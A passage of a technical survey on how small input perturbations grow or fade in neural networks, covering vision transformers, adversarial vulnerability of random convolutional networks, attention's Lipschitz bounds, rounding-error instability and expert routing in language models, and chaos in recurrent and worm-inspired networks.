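A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. Later layers combine the tokens through attention, which takes weighted averages of them. Cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches and converting them to tokens is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16, which shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold in a single step. After a one-pixel shift, every patch contains a different set of pixels.

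One fix is to let the image determine where the grid starts. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) describes trying every offset of the grid and keeping the one with the highest score, much as the crop-selection method does. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Alias-Free ViT* on XCiT-Small, a transformer that also contains convolutions. Shifts by whole pixels, with pixels wrapping around the image edges, no longer changed any labels, but shifts that included half pixels still changed 6% of them.

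The paper's own design filters out fast variations throughout the network and uses a form of attention that preserves shifts. It changed its label for about 0.5% of images under either kind of shift, compared with 9% to 10% for the original design. Under the worst of 169 whole-pixel shifts for each image, the original's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the new design's fell from 81.8% to 81.3%. Training the new design took 487 hours instead of 69, mostly because of the filtering. It also did best under more realistic shifts, which its theory does not cover.

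The position of the grid also matters for tasks that label every pixel, especially near object boundaries. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) ran a transformer four times with the grid offset by half a patch in each direction and averaged the results. On street scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.9% to 53.5%. Averaging over four ordinary shifts gave 53.2%, so the systematic offsets add little, and the method takes four times the compute of a single run.

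### Most random convolutional networks have small adversarial perturbations

Convolutional networks are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, even without downsampling. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* for networks with random weights, including a random final layer that outputs one number whose sign is the predicted class.

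The proof requires the depth to stay fixed as the image grows. The number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next and must be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of image positions. The activation function must have bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

Take an input $x$ of $d$ values, none larger than 1 in size. The theorem states that, with probability at least 95% over the random weights, one step along the gradient changes the predicted class, and the length of this step has a limit that does not grow with the image. If most values of $x$ are well away from zero, $\|x\|$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation has a length of order

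$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, this is about 0.26% of its length, times a constant the theorem does not specify. This order is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of this size.

The argument rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant $a$ in size. Its gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays above $2C/3$. Following the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore moves the output by at least

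$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. Some further work shows that a single straight step is enough.

The third fact is the hard one to prove, because it requires that no layer stretch any direction too much. Standard results on random matrices assume independent entries, whereas a convolution reuses the same few weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel handle this with a Fourier decomposition, which writes the input as a sum of waves. A convolution preserves the frequency of each wave, so its very large matrix splits into small separate blocks, one for each frequency. Each block is small enough for the standard methods, and an unusually large singular value is so unlikely in any one block that probably none of the blocks has one.

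The singular values of every layer then lie between two constants. These networks are vulnerable even without a large gain, because the output stays near 1 in size while the length of the input grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem covers only untrained networks.

### Which spatial frequencies networks react to

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles across an image. Broad shapes have low frequencies, and fine texture has high ones. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) measured the frequencies in the feature maps of a ResNet and a vision transformer. Convolutions amplified high frequencies, while attention reduced them except in the earliest layers, as expected of an averaging operation. Random high-frequency noise hurt the ResNet most, and low-frequency noise hurt the transformer most.

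*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) also finds, through theoretical analysis, that attention acts as a low-pass filter and that skip connections only slow the loss of high frequencies. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), a transformer captured the low-frequency content of images better than a ResNet but the high-frequency content less well.

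Adversarial perturbations against convolutional networks and transformers differ in a similar way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 images, removed all frequencies above a cutoff and then gradually raised the cutoff. With only low frequencies left, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well. As higher frequencies returned, their accuracy on attacked images peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Blurring an image should therefore remove more of an attack on a convolutional network than of one on a transformer, though an attacker who knows about the blur can concentrate the perturbation in the frequencies that survive it.

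These findings suggest that making a network rely on lower frequencies would make it more robust. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) compared 14 people with 76 networks and found that people recognise objects using a band only one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that, among convolutional networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, those that relied more on the human band were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

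They then tested whether the band caused the robustness. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled everything outside a chosen range of frequencies, so that only that range carried useful information. Networks trained towards the human band did rely on it more, but they became less robust than ordinary ones. Training towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequencies far more than matching brain activity had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main source of the robustness.

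## Attention and transformers

Most language models are transformers whose tokens represent words or pieces of words, instead of image patches as in vision transformers. A transformer updates its tokens through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Each of these has a skip connection around it, and a normalisation layer usually rescales its input vectors.

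An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights that stay fixed after training. Attention computes its weights from the input, so a perturbation changes both the values the layer averages and the weights it gives them.

### How attention works and why it can switch abruptly

An attention layer has three learned matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. For each token $x_i$ it computes a query $Qx_i$, a key $Kx_i$ and a value $Vx_i$. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

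$$s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)\cdot(Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,Vx_j.$$

A transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

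The exponential makes the weights very sensitive when two scores are nearly tied. Suppose a token attends to two others, A and B, and A's score minus B's is $100d$, where $d$ is the difference between them in some feature. The weight on A is then $1/(1+e^{-100d})$. If $d$ moves from −0.02 to +0.02, this weight jumps from 0.12 to 0.88. If A's value is 1 and B's is 0, the output changes by 0.76, 19 times the change in $d$.

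If $d$ instead moves from 0.08 to 0.12, A already has almost all the weight and the output changes by 0.0003, a gain below 0.01. The same attention layer can therefore amplify a perturbation strongly near a tie and damp it almost completely elsewhere.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the gain of dot-product attention has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Their argument already works when every token is a single number. Let the score of $x_j$ for $x_i$ be $a x_i x_j$ with $a > 0$, and let each token be its own value. If $x_i = 0$, every score for token $i$ is zero, so all $N$ weights are equal and the output is the plain average. The derivative of this output with respect to $x_i$ is

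$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The more spread out the tokens are, the faster the attention weights shift when $x_i$ moves away from zero. The variance of the tokens is unbounded, so the derivative is too.

For three tokens, 0, $s$ and $-s$, with $a = 1$, the derivative is $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. The output is an average, so it stays between $-s$ and $s$, and the steep part has to be short. For $s = 100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 raises its output from 0 to about 99, and moving it further changes the output very little.

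Kim and colleagues also describe a version of attention with a finite Lipschitz constant. It scores tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to project both. Distant tokens get exponentially small weights, so they can't make the variance arbitrarily large. The upper bound on the constant still grows with the number of tokens, roughly as $\sqrt{N}\log N$.

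### Bounds for inputs of limited size

A real transformer doesn't feed arbitrarily large tokens into attention, because the normalisation layer fixes their size. With its learned scale at 1, a token of 768 numbers has length $\sqrt{768}$, about 28. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one attention head on $n$ tokens is at most

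$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}, \qquad A = \frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

With $\|A\| = \|V\| = 1$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400. With $R = 28$, it is about 27,000 for 100 tokens. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that the lack of a global constant matters little in practice, because a transformer has a finite set of possible inputs. The constant over those inputs is finite, but it can still be very large.

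The growth with $\sqrt{n}$ occurs because all $n$ tokens can put their attention on the same one. A change of length $\|\delta\|$ in that token's value then changes every output by the same amount, so the change in the whole sequence has length $\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|$. Castin and colleagues proved that this rate is attainable for sequences up to a length that increases exponentially with $R^2$. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, that limit is far longer than any text.

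They also measured the local constant on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news stories. It grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so it rose about 1.8 times from 10 to 100 tokens, compared with 3.2 times at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt{n}$. Inputs built to be sensitive did reach the worst-case rate. The exception was the trained version of GPT-2, whose constant sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on ordinary text, apparently because its token vectors also became larger in longer passages, even after normalisation.

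### What each part of a block does to a perturbation

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied each part of a block at the inputs a trained language model actually produces. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and they got qualitatively the same results on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The feed-forward network amplified perturbations. Its largest gain was above 1 in every layer, and its mean squared gain for a random direction was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both gains rose towards the end of the model.

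The largest gain of attention, measured over the whole sequence, was also above 1 in every layer and grew roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. Jaca and colleagues separate a perturbation's effect on the values from its effect on the attention weights. They argue that the change in the values cannot amplify a perturbation by more than the norm of the value and output matrices, because attention only averages the values, and they attribute the remaining amplification to the change in the weights. This argument is correct for the largest change in any single token but fails for the whole sequence, where copying one token's change into many outputs is enough to produce $\sqrt{n}$ growth. Some of the amplification they measured may therefore come from copying.

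Both models divide each token by its root-mean-square size, much as layer normalisation does. This formula removes the part of a perturbation that points along the token and shrinks the rest if earlier layers have made the token large.

The skip connection carries the original vector past all this, so even the part of the perturbation that normalisation removed persists.

To see the combined effect, Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token and followed the difference through all the layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was nearly proportional to the size of the original perturbation (fitted exponent 0.993). The model therefore behaved almost like a fixed linear map for perturbations of this size, with no sign of the abrupt switching that attention allows. Below about 0.0005 the proportionality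 broke down because the model's 16-bit numbers could not represent smaller differences.

### Training stretches each layer more and aligns the layers less

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports how these gains change during training, using saved versions of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, from before training to the end of it. The measure for each block is the logarithm of its largest gain minus the logarithm of the signal's growth. For the whole model, it is the logarithm of the largest gain from the first block to the last, divided by the number of layers.

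Alignment is the ratio of the logarithm of the whole model's largest gain to the sum of the logarithms of the individual blocks' largest gains. It is 1 if every block maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next block stretches most.

| | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Pythia-160M, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single block | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole model | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
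| Alignment | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

As Pythia-160M trained, the most a typical block could amplify a perturbation relative to the signal rose from about 1.8-fold to 8.8-fold. The largest gain of the whole model rose from about 220 to 1,050, far below the product of the trained blocks' largest gains, which exceeds $10^{13}$.

A gain of 1,050 also overstates the model's sensitivity, because the signal grows as well. Judging from the published averages, it grows roughly a hundredfold or more in either trained model. Relative to the signal, the largest gain is about ten at most, roughly what it was before training.

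The measurements cover only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and both models are tiny by current standards. The paper leaves open whether the pattern holds in large models.

### Rounding errors as perturbations

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so almost every step of a network's arithmetic adds a small rounding error. The errors differ between machines because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

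In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how numerical errors spread through Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly using 32-bit numbers. They added tiny perturbations to the vectors entering each model and measured the change in its final internal state, which it uses to compute next-token scores. The prompts were factual questions and harmful requests, with 100 of each for Llama and 10 of each for GPT-OSS.

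They found three regimes, depending on the size of the perturbation:

- **Stable:** the perturbation disappears in rounding and the final state is identical to the last bit. For one prompt, this held up to a size of about $9 \times 10^{-11}$ on average over 4,096 directions. The threshold depends on the input.
- **Chaotic:** just above the threshold, rounding errors determine the result. At $10^{-10}$, perturbations in very different directions grew by similar, very large factors, even in directions where the Jacobian predicts almost no gain.
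- **Signal-dominated:** for much larger perturbations, such as 0.1, the effect of the input change exceeds the rounding errors, and directions with larger singular values are amplified more.

The paper calls the mechanism an "avalanche effect". In the early layers, a tiny change either vanishes or survives rounding, and later layers amplify whatever survives.

When Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in very small steps, most steps changed nothing, so the median gain was exactly zero. A few steps produced a sudden small jump, and dividing these jumps by the far smaller steps gave mean gains between 260,000 and 8.8 million. The final state moved by a total of no more than 0.015 in each of the four combinations of model and prompt set, and by about 0.0003 or less in three of them.

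Rounding can also make the actual perturbation larger than intended. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ apart, so a change of $10^{-10}$ either disappears or moves the number to the next available value, about nine times as far as intended.

"Chaos" is therefore a loose description. Averaging many runs with slightly different inputs largely removed the effect. In one direction where the Jacobian's gain is 615, a single run suggested a gain above 900, while averages over 100 runs settled near 600. The function the model approximates is much smoother than its rounded version. Using 64-bit numbers moved the thresholds to smaller perturbations and a 16-bit format moved them to larger ones, but all three regimes remained in both cases.

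Islam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rounding errors cause a significant fraction of the failures in systems where several language models work together.

### Hard switches between experts

However steep attention becomes, its output still changes continuously. Many large language models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, whose output can jump. Such a layer replaces a block's feed-forward network with a set of parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run. The layer's output is a weighted average of their outputs, with softmax weights.

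Suppose $k = 2$ and three experts score 2, 1 and just under 1. The first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An arbitrarily small change in the token can lift the third expert above the second, which moves the 0.27 weight to the third. The output then jumps by 0.27 times the difference between the outputs of those two experts. The jump does not shrink with the perturbation, so the gain is unbounded, even for bounded inputs.

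In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how often inputs come near such boundaries. Almost all the space near a boundary is near a tie between just two experts, because ties between three or more are much rarer. They also modelled a token that drifts in many small random steps. By the time the token's typical drift towards the nearest boundary equals its distance from it, there is at least a 32% chance that the token has crossed some boundary.

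One test showed the jump in an image classifier with 32 experts per layer, four of which run. As the perturbation shrank towards zero, the difference in output did not shrink with it. The input was chosen for its large jump, so the test doesn't establish how big a typical jump is.

Their remedy phases an expert in gradually as its score approaches the cutoff, which makes the output continuous. In a small language model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 35.5 to 34.4 on clean text and from 44.2 to 42.9 on text altered by an attack. The smoother model predicted better but was no more robust, since the attack raised perplexity by about 24% without the remedy and 25% with it. The smoother model also used an average of half an expert more per token.

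Rounding errors alone can change many of the routing choices in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B in two programs, one designed for generating text and one for training. The programs perform the same calculation but round differently. About 10% of the routers selected different experts, and 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer.

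The two programs' token probabilities also differed more than in a model without experts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. When Ma and colleagues forced the training program to use the experts the other program had selected, the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B fell to 0.00075. Differences in expert selection therefore account for nearly 90% of the excess over Qwen3-8B. In reinforcement learning, one program writes the text and the other updates the weights, so these differences can send updates to experts that took no part in writing the text.

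### A different internal state is not always a different answer

A gap of 0.0015 is small, equivalent to the probability of every token differing by about 5% between the two programs. Almost every token took a different path, yet the predictions hardly changed on average, partly because rounding can only swap experts whose scores are nearly tied at the cutoff, and these have the smallest weights among the selected experts. The larger changes matter more, and tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the model without experts.

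A token's path through the experts can change without affecting the output. In the simplest case, described by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Router Drift Control*, two experts with equal weights compute the same result for a token, so swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reports that routers in trained models are often stable and that changes in routing reduce accuracy only slightly. But the analysis in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) suggests that a model without specialised experts can do better when a perturbation is large enough to send an input to the wrong specialist.

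Whether the next token changes depends on the margin between the two highest scores. In the rounding study, the margin hardly moved for ordinary prompts. For Llama on factual questions, where the internal state moved most, the margin averaged 0.54 and never fell below 0.50. Islam and colleagues also constructed an input where two tokens were almost exactly tied and tested a grid of perturbations of up to $10^{-8}$ in each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different tokens, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate regions.

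A model may generate many tokens before two candidates for the next one have nearly equal scores. Jaca and colleagues slightly perturbed a prompt and compared the text generated from it with the text generated from the original, always choosing the highest-scoring token. In about 90% of cases, the two texts were identical at first and only the model's internal states differed, by an amount that sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the states diverged quickly, because each generated token becomes part of the model's next input.

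Attention carries the perturbation forward until a token changes. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. They also stayed the same with a window of intermediate length, because the perturbed prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. With a long window, the prompt stayed in the window and the texts eventually diverged.

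## Recurrent networks and feedback

A language model takes each token it generates back in as input. A recurrent network has a loop of this kind inside it. It reads a sequence one item at a time, for example the frames of a video, and carries an internal state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. Vogt (2023), in *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology*, writes the state of a standard recurrent network at step $t$ as

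$$h_t = \rho(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $U$, $W$ and $b$ are the same at every step. Perturbing a single frame changes the state at that step, and $U$ passes the change on to later states, even if the later frames are unperturbed.

### Differences that fade, grow or build up

If we treat each time step as a layer, a recurrent network is a very deep network, and the Lyapunov exponent gives the growth of a difference per step. Successive layers of an ordinary deep network rarely stretch the same direction most, but a recurrent network applies the same matrix $U$ at every step. If $U$ stretches some direction by 1.05 without turning it, and the activation function doesn't interfere, a difference in that direction grows 11-fold in 50 steps and about 130-fold in 100. A network that processes one frame per step from a camera running at 30 frames per second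 reaches 100 steps in a little over three seconds.

New input also arrives at every step, so a lasting error can build up even in a network that damps every single disturbance. Take one unit that computes $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. A one-off change of 1 in the input shrinks to 0.35 after ten steps. But if every input is too high by 0.1, as it might be with a badly calibrated sensor, the errors add up to

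$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.9} = 1,$$

ten times the error in each input. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, the factor is 100. A unit that retains its input for longer also accumulates lasting errors for longer.

The two most common recurrent designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), control how quickly differences in their state fade by using gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state. If a gate multiplies a stored value by 0.99 at each step, 37% of a difference in that value remains after 100 steps. If the gate is at 0.5, 0.1% remains after ten. The network computes the gates from its input and state, so its sensitivity varies from step to step, and a perturbation can also change how quickly the state fades. Vogt perturbed the inputs of trained recurrent networks and found that their predictions changed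 most at the steps where the factors used to compute the Lyapunov exponents were largest.

### Chaos in random recurrent networks

The classic result on random recurrent networks dates from 1988, when Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied a large number $N$ of units that all feed one another and get no input from outside. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, give their model as

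$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j} J_{ij}\tanh(x_j).$$

Time is continuous here, and the term $-x_i$ is a leak that pulls each unit back towards zero. The weights $J_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. The coupling gain $g$ sets how strongly the units drive one another.

Chaos begins when $g$ passes 1, because the network's resting state becomes unstable there. If every $x_i$ is zero, the network stays at rest. Near that state, $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, so a small disturbance $y$ changes at the rate $-y + Jy$. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix like $J$ fill a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane, and the leak subtracts 1 from each. The fastest-growing disturbance therefore grows at the rate $g - 1$, which is positive only when $g$ exceeds 1.

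With $g = 0.8$, every disturbance dies out, the slowest shrinking by about 18% per unit of time. With $g = 1.2$, some disturbances grow until tanh flattens and limits them. In a large network the activity then keeps fluctuating irregularly, and two copies that start in almost the same state drift apart exponentially. In mean-field theory, layered tanh networks without biases have the same border between damping and growth, at a weight variance of 1.

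### How an input suppresses chaos

A network with $g$ above 1 can stop being chaotic when it receives a strong input. Schuecker and colleagues gave each unit its own rapidly fluctuating random input and compared two copies of the network that received the same input but started in slightly different states. In one of their examples, with an input strength of 0.35, chaos began only at $g = 1.48$.

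Part of the reason is that the input pushes units towards the flat ends of tanh, where they pass on less of a difference. Wainrib and Galtier (2014), in *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent*, work in discrete steps, which makes this effect easy to calculate. If $v$ is the variance of the totals that the units compute at a given step, a step of their network without a leak multiplies the squared length of a small difference by

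$$\frac{g^2}{\sqrt{1+\pi v}}.$$

At $g = 1.5$ without input, the variance $v$ settles at about 0.89. Each step then multiplies the square of a small difference by about 1.15, so the difference itself grows about 35-fold in 50 steps. An input that adds 0.5 to the variance at every step raises $v$ to about 1.66. The factor falls to about 0.90, and only 8% of the difference is left after 50 steps.

Schuecker and colleagues found that in continuous time, the input also makes the state change faster. The directions in which a difference can grow therefore keep changing, and the difference doesn't stay in any of them long enough to grow much. As a result, for some values of $g$, the network amplifies some differences at every moment, yet every small difference eventually dies out. Networks in this range were also the best at retaining a trace of earlier inputs.

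When differences in state die out, two copies of a network that start differently but receive the same input sequence end up in the same state. Engineers rely on this in echo state networks, which are recurrent networks whose random internal weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights that read out the state. Such a network has the echo state property if its past inputs alone determine its state. Without this property, the same input can lead to different states depending on how the network started, and a readout trained on one of them is of little use for the others.

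The property is guaranteed for every input if the largest singular value of the weight matrix is below 1. In a large random matrix the largest singular value is $2g$, so the guarantee covers only $g < 0.5$. Above $g = 1$ the property fails when the input is zero. Between 0.5 and 1 it usually holds in practice, because the direction that one step amplifies most is rarely the direction that the next step amplifies most. For a sine-wave input, Wainrib and Galtier estimate that the property holds up to about $g = 1.6$. A network that depends on its input for stability in this way can become chaotic when the signal weakens, so testing it only with strong signals would not reveal the problem.

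An input's effect on chaos depends on whether the units share it, as well as on its strength. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022), in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*, studied networks whose units on average inhibit one another strongly, as in many brain circuits. An input that was the same for all units had to be much stronger to stop the chaos than one that varied independently from unit to unit, because the inhibition cancelled most of the shared signal. The strength needed grew with the square root of the number of units for a shared input, but levelled off for independent inputs.

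### Wiring density and Kauffman's networks

The number of inputs to each unit also affects whether differences grow. The simplest example is the random Boolean network, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1969 as a model of genes switching one another on and off. Each unit is either on or off and reads $K$ other units chosen at random. A random table gives the unit's next value for each combination of inputs, and each entry in the table is "on" with probability $p$.

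Now flip one unit. On average it feeds $K$ others. Each of those now looks up a different row of its table, and two independent rows disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, the chance that one is on and the other off. One flipped unit therefore flips on average

$$2p(1-p)K$$

others at the next step. With $p = 1/2$ this is $K/2$, so the border between dying out and spreading lies at two inputs per unit. The table follows a single flip in a network large enough that its effects rarely meet in the first ten steps. The last column comes from the same argument once many units differ.

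| Inputs per unit | Units flipped after 1 step | After 10 steps | Share of units that differ in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 58 | 38% |

At $K = 2$ the average number of differing units stays at 1, but most single flips die out and a few spread widely for a time. At $K = 3$ two nearly identical networks end up differing in 38% of their units, not far from the 50% expected of two unrelated states. The threshold changes when the tables favor one output value. If each entry takes that value with probability $p = 0.9$, a flip affects $0.18K$ other units on average, so the network damps differences with up to five inputs per unit.

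The border at two inputs does not carry over to trained networks. In a Boolean network, flipping one input sends a unit to a new random row of its table, however many other inputs it has. A unit with weights adds up its inputs, so each can have a small effect when there are hundreds of them. The border then depends on the number of connections multiplied by the typical squared weight. Wainrib and Galtier calculate where it lies for random networks in which each unit reads a fraction $\alpha$ of the others. Without a leak or an input, it is at $g = 1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $g$ still sets the size of the individual weights. Removing nine tenths of the connections therefore raises the border from $g = 1$ to about 3.2.

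Removing connections therefore damps small differences if the remaining weights keep their size. The effect disappears if those weights become 3.2 times larger, and training can enlarge them. These calculations also assume random weights, whereas training arranges them in patterns. The effect of $p$ still has a close counterpart in trained networks, because a unit on the flat part of its activation function gives nearly the same output for most inputs and so passes on little of any difference between them.

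### Neural circuit policies

The best-known attempt to get robustness from sparse recurrent wiring is a car-steering controller modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*). A convolutional network turns each camera image into 32 numbers, which 19 artificial neurons turn into a steering command. Signals pass from the 32 inputs through interneurons and command neurons to a motor neuron, and the command neurons also send signals to one another.

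The controller has 253 connections, or synapses. If every neuron read all 32 inputs and all 19 neurons, there would be 969 connections, so the controller has about a quarter of those possible. Each neuron still receives about 13 connections on average, far more than Kauffman's border of two.

The neurons themselves are unusual too. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, describes them as liquid time-constant neurons, because the speed at which they respond varies with their input. In its simplest form, a neuron with state $x$ and one synapse obeys

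$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + f\right)x + fA,$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed time constant, $f \ge 0$ is the current strength of the synapse and $A$ is the level towards which the synapse pulls the state. For a given $f$, a difference in $x$ shrinks at the rate $1/\tau + f$, so a strongly driven neuron sheds a disturbance faster. The state also stays between 0 and $A$ once it is there. These facts don't make a whole network stable, because $f$ depends on other neurons, and a loop through several of them can still amplify.

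Lechner and colleagues compared the controller with a purely feedforward convolutional network, an LSTM and a continuous-time recurrent network with fixed time constants. The last two also had convolutional layers in front. All four drove a real car on a private test track, first with clean images and then with random noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 added to the camera input. The small controller was the most robust. The LSTM had best predicted a human driver's steering from recordings, but it did not drive properly under disturbances, so accuracy on recorded data did not reliably indicate how well a network would drive.

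The controller's size is a misleading guide to the size of the whole system. The system has about 75,000 trainable parameters, according to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), and nearly all of them must belong to the convolutional part, which the noise reaches first. Yuan (2020) reports that the system is 63 times smaller than the feedforward network and that its control part is 970 times sparser than the LSTM's. Because the size, wiring and neuron model all differ at once, the road test can't show which of them made the controller robust.

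### Later tests of sparse, worm-inspired networks

Simulating liquid neurons is slow because a computer must solve their equations in many small steps. In *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) replaced the equations with a direct formula, and most later work uses one version or the other. The evidence on noise has been mixed.

The closest repeat of the noise test gave the opposite result. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025), in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, trained networks to predict how cells in a salamander's retina respond to video. Two of the networks combined the worm-inspired wiring with liquid neurons or their closed-form successors. When the images contained random noise with a standard deviation of 25 or 50 brightness steps (out of 255), both lost a larger share of their accuracy than a plain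 convolutional network and an LSTM. However, the networks received 40 frames at once as a single stacked image, and the recurrent part took only one step per prediction. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a difference in input grows or shrinks over repeated recurrent steps.

Steering tests have not consistently favoured these networks either. *Depth Matters* (2025) added noise to the input of networks that steer a vehicle using colour and depth images, in a closed loop where each command changes what the camera sees next. Of the four networks it analysed, one with an LSTM was best at keeping its focus on the same parts of the image, ahead of one with closed-form liquid neurons. The LSTM network also drove without crashing at noise variances up to 0.3. The four networks combined colour and depth in different ways, which may have affected the results more than their recurrent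 parts did.

The most controlled evidence in favour of the worm's circuit comes from a robot-arm experiment in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026). The experiment kept the vision system and the part that produces the movements fixed and swapped only the core between them. When the images were noisy, the speed of the core's internal motion deviated from its noise-free course by 0.03 for the worm circuit, 0.28 for an LSTM, 0.35 for a transformer, 0.59 for a random recurrent network and 0.62 for a plain feedforward network.

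Recurrence alone cannot explain that advantage, since the random recurrent network did almost as badly as the feedforward one. The worm circuit differs from the others in both its wiring and its detailed model of each neuron, so either could be the cause. A core that barely reacts to noise might also react too little to useful changes in the image, and this measure would not detect that problem.

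In ordinary designs, the kind of disturbance can matter more than whether the network is recurrent. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) compared the three on classifying signals from automated driving systems. It scored them by macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. All three did worst when the timing of the signals was jittered. From the mildest to the strongest jitter, the GRU fell from 0.497 to 0.437, the LSTM from 0.502 to 0.431 and the transformer from 0.527 to 0.461, so the losses were nearly the same.

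### A language model that reads its own blended output

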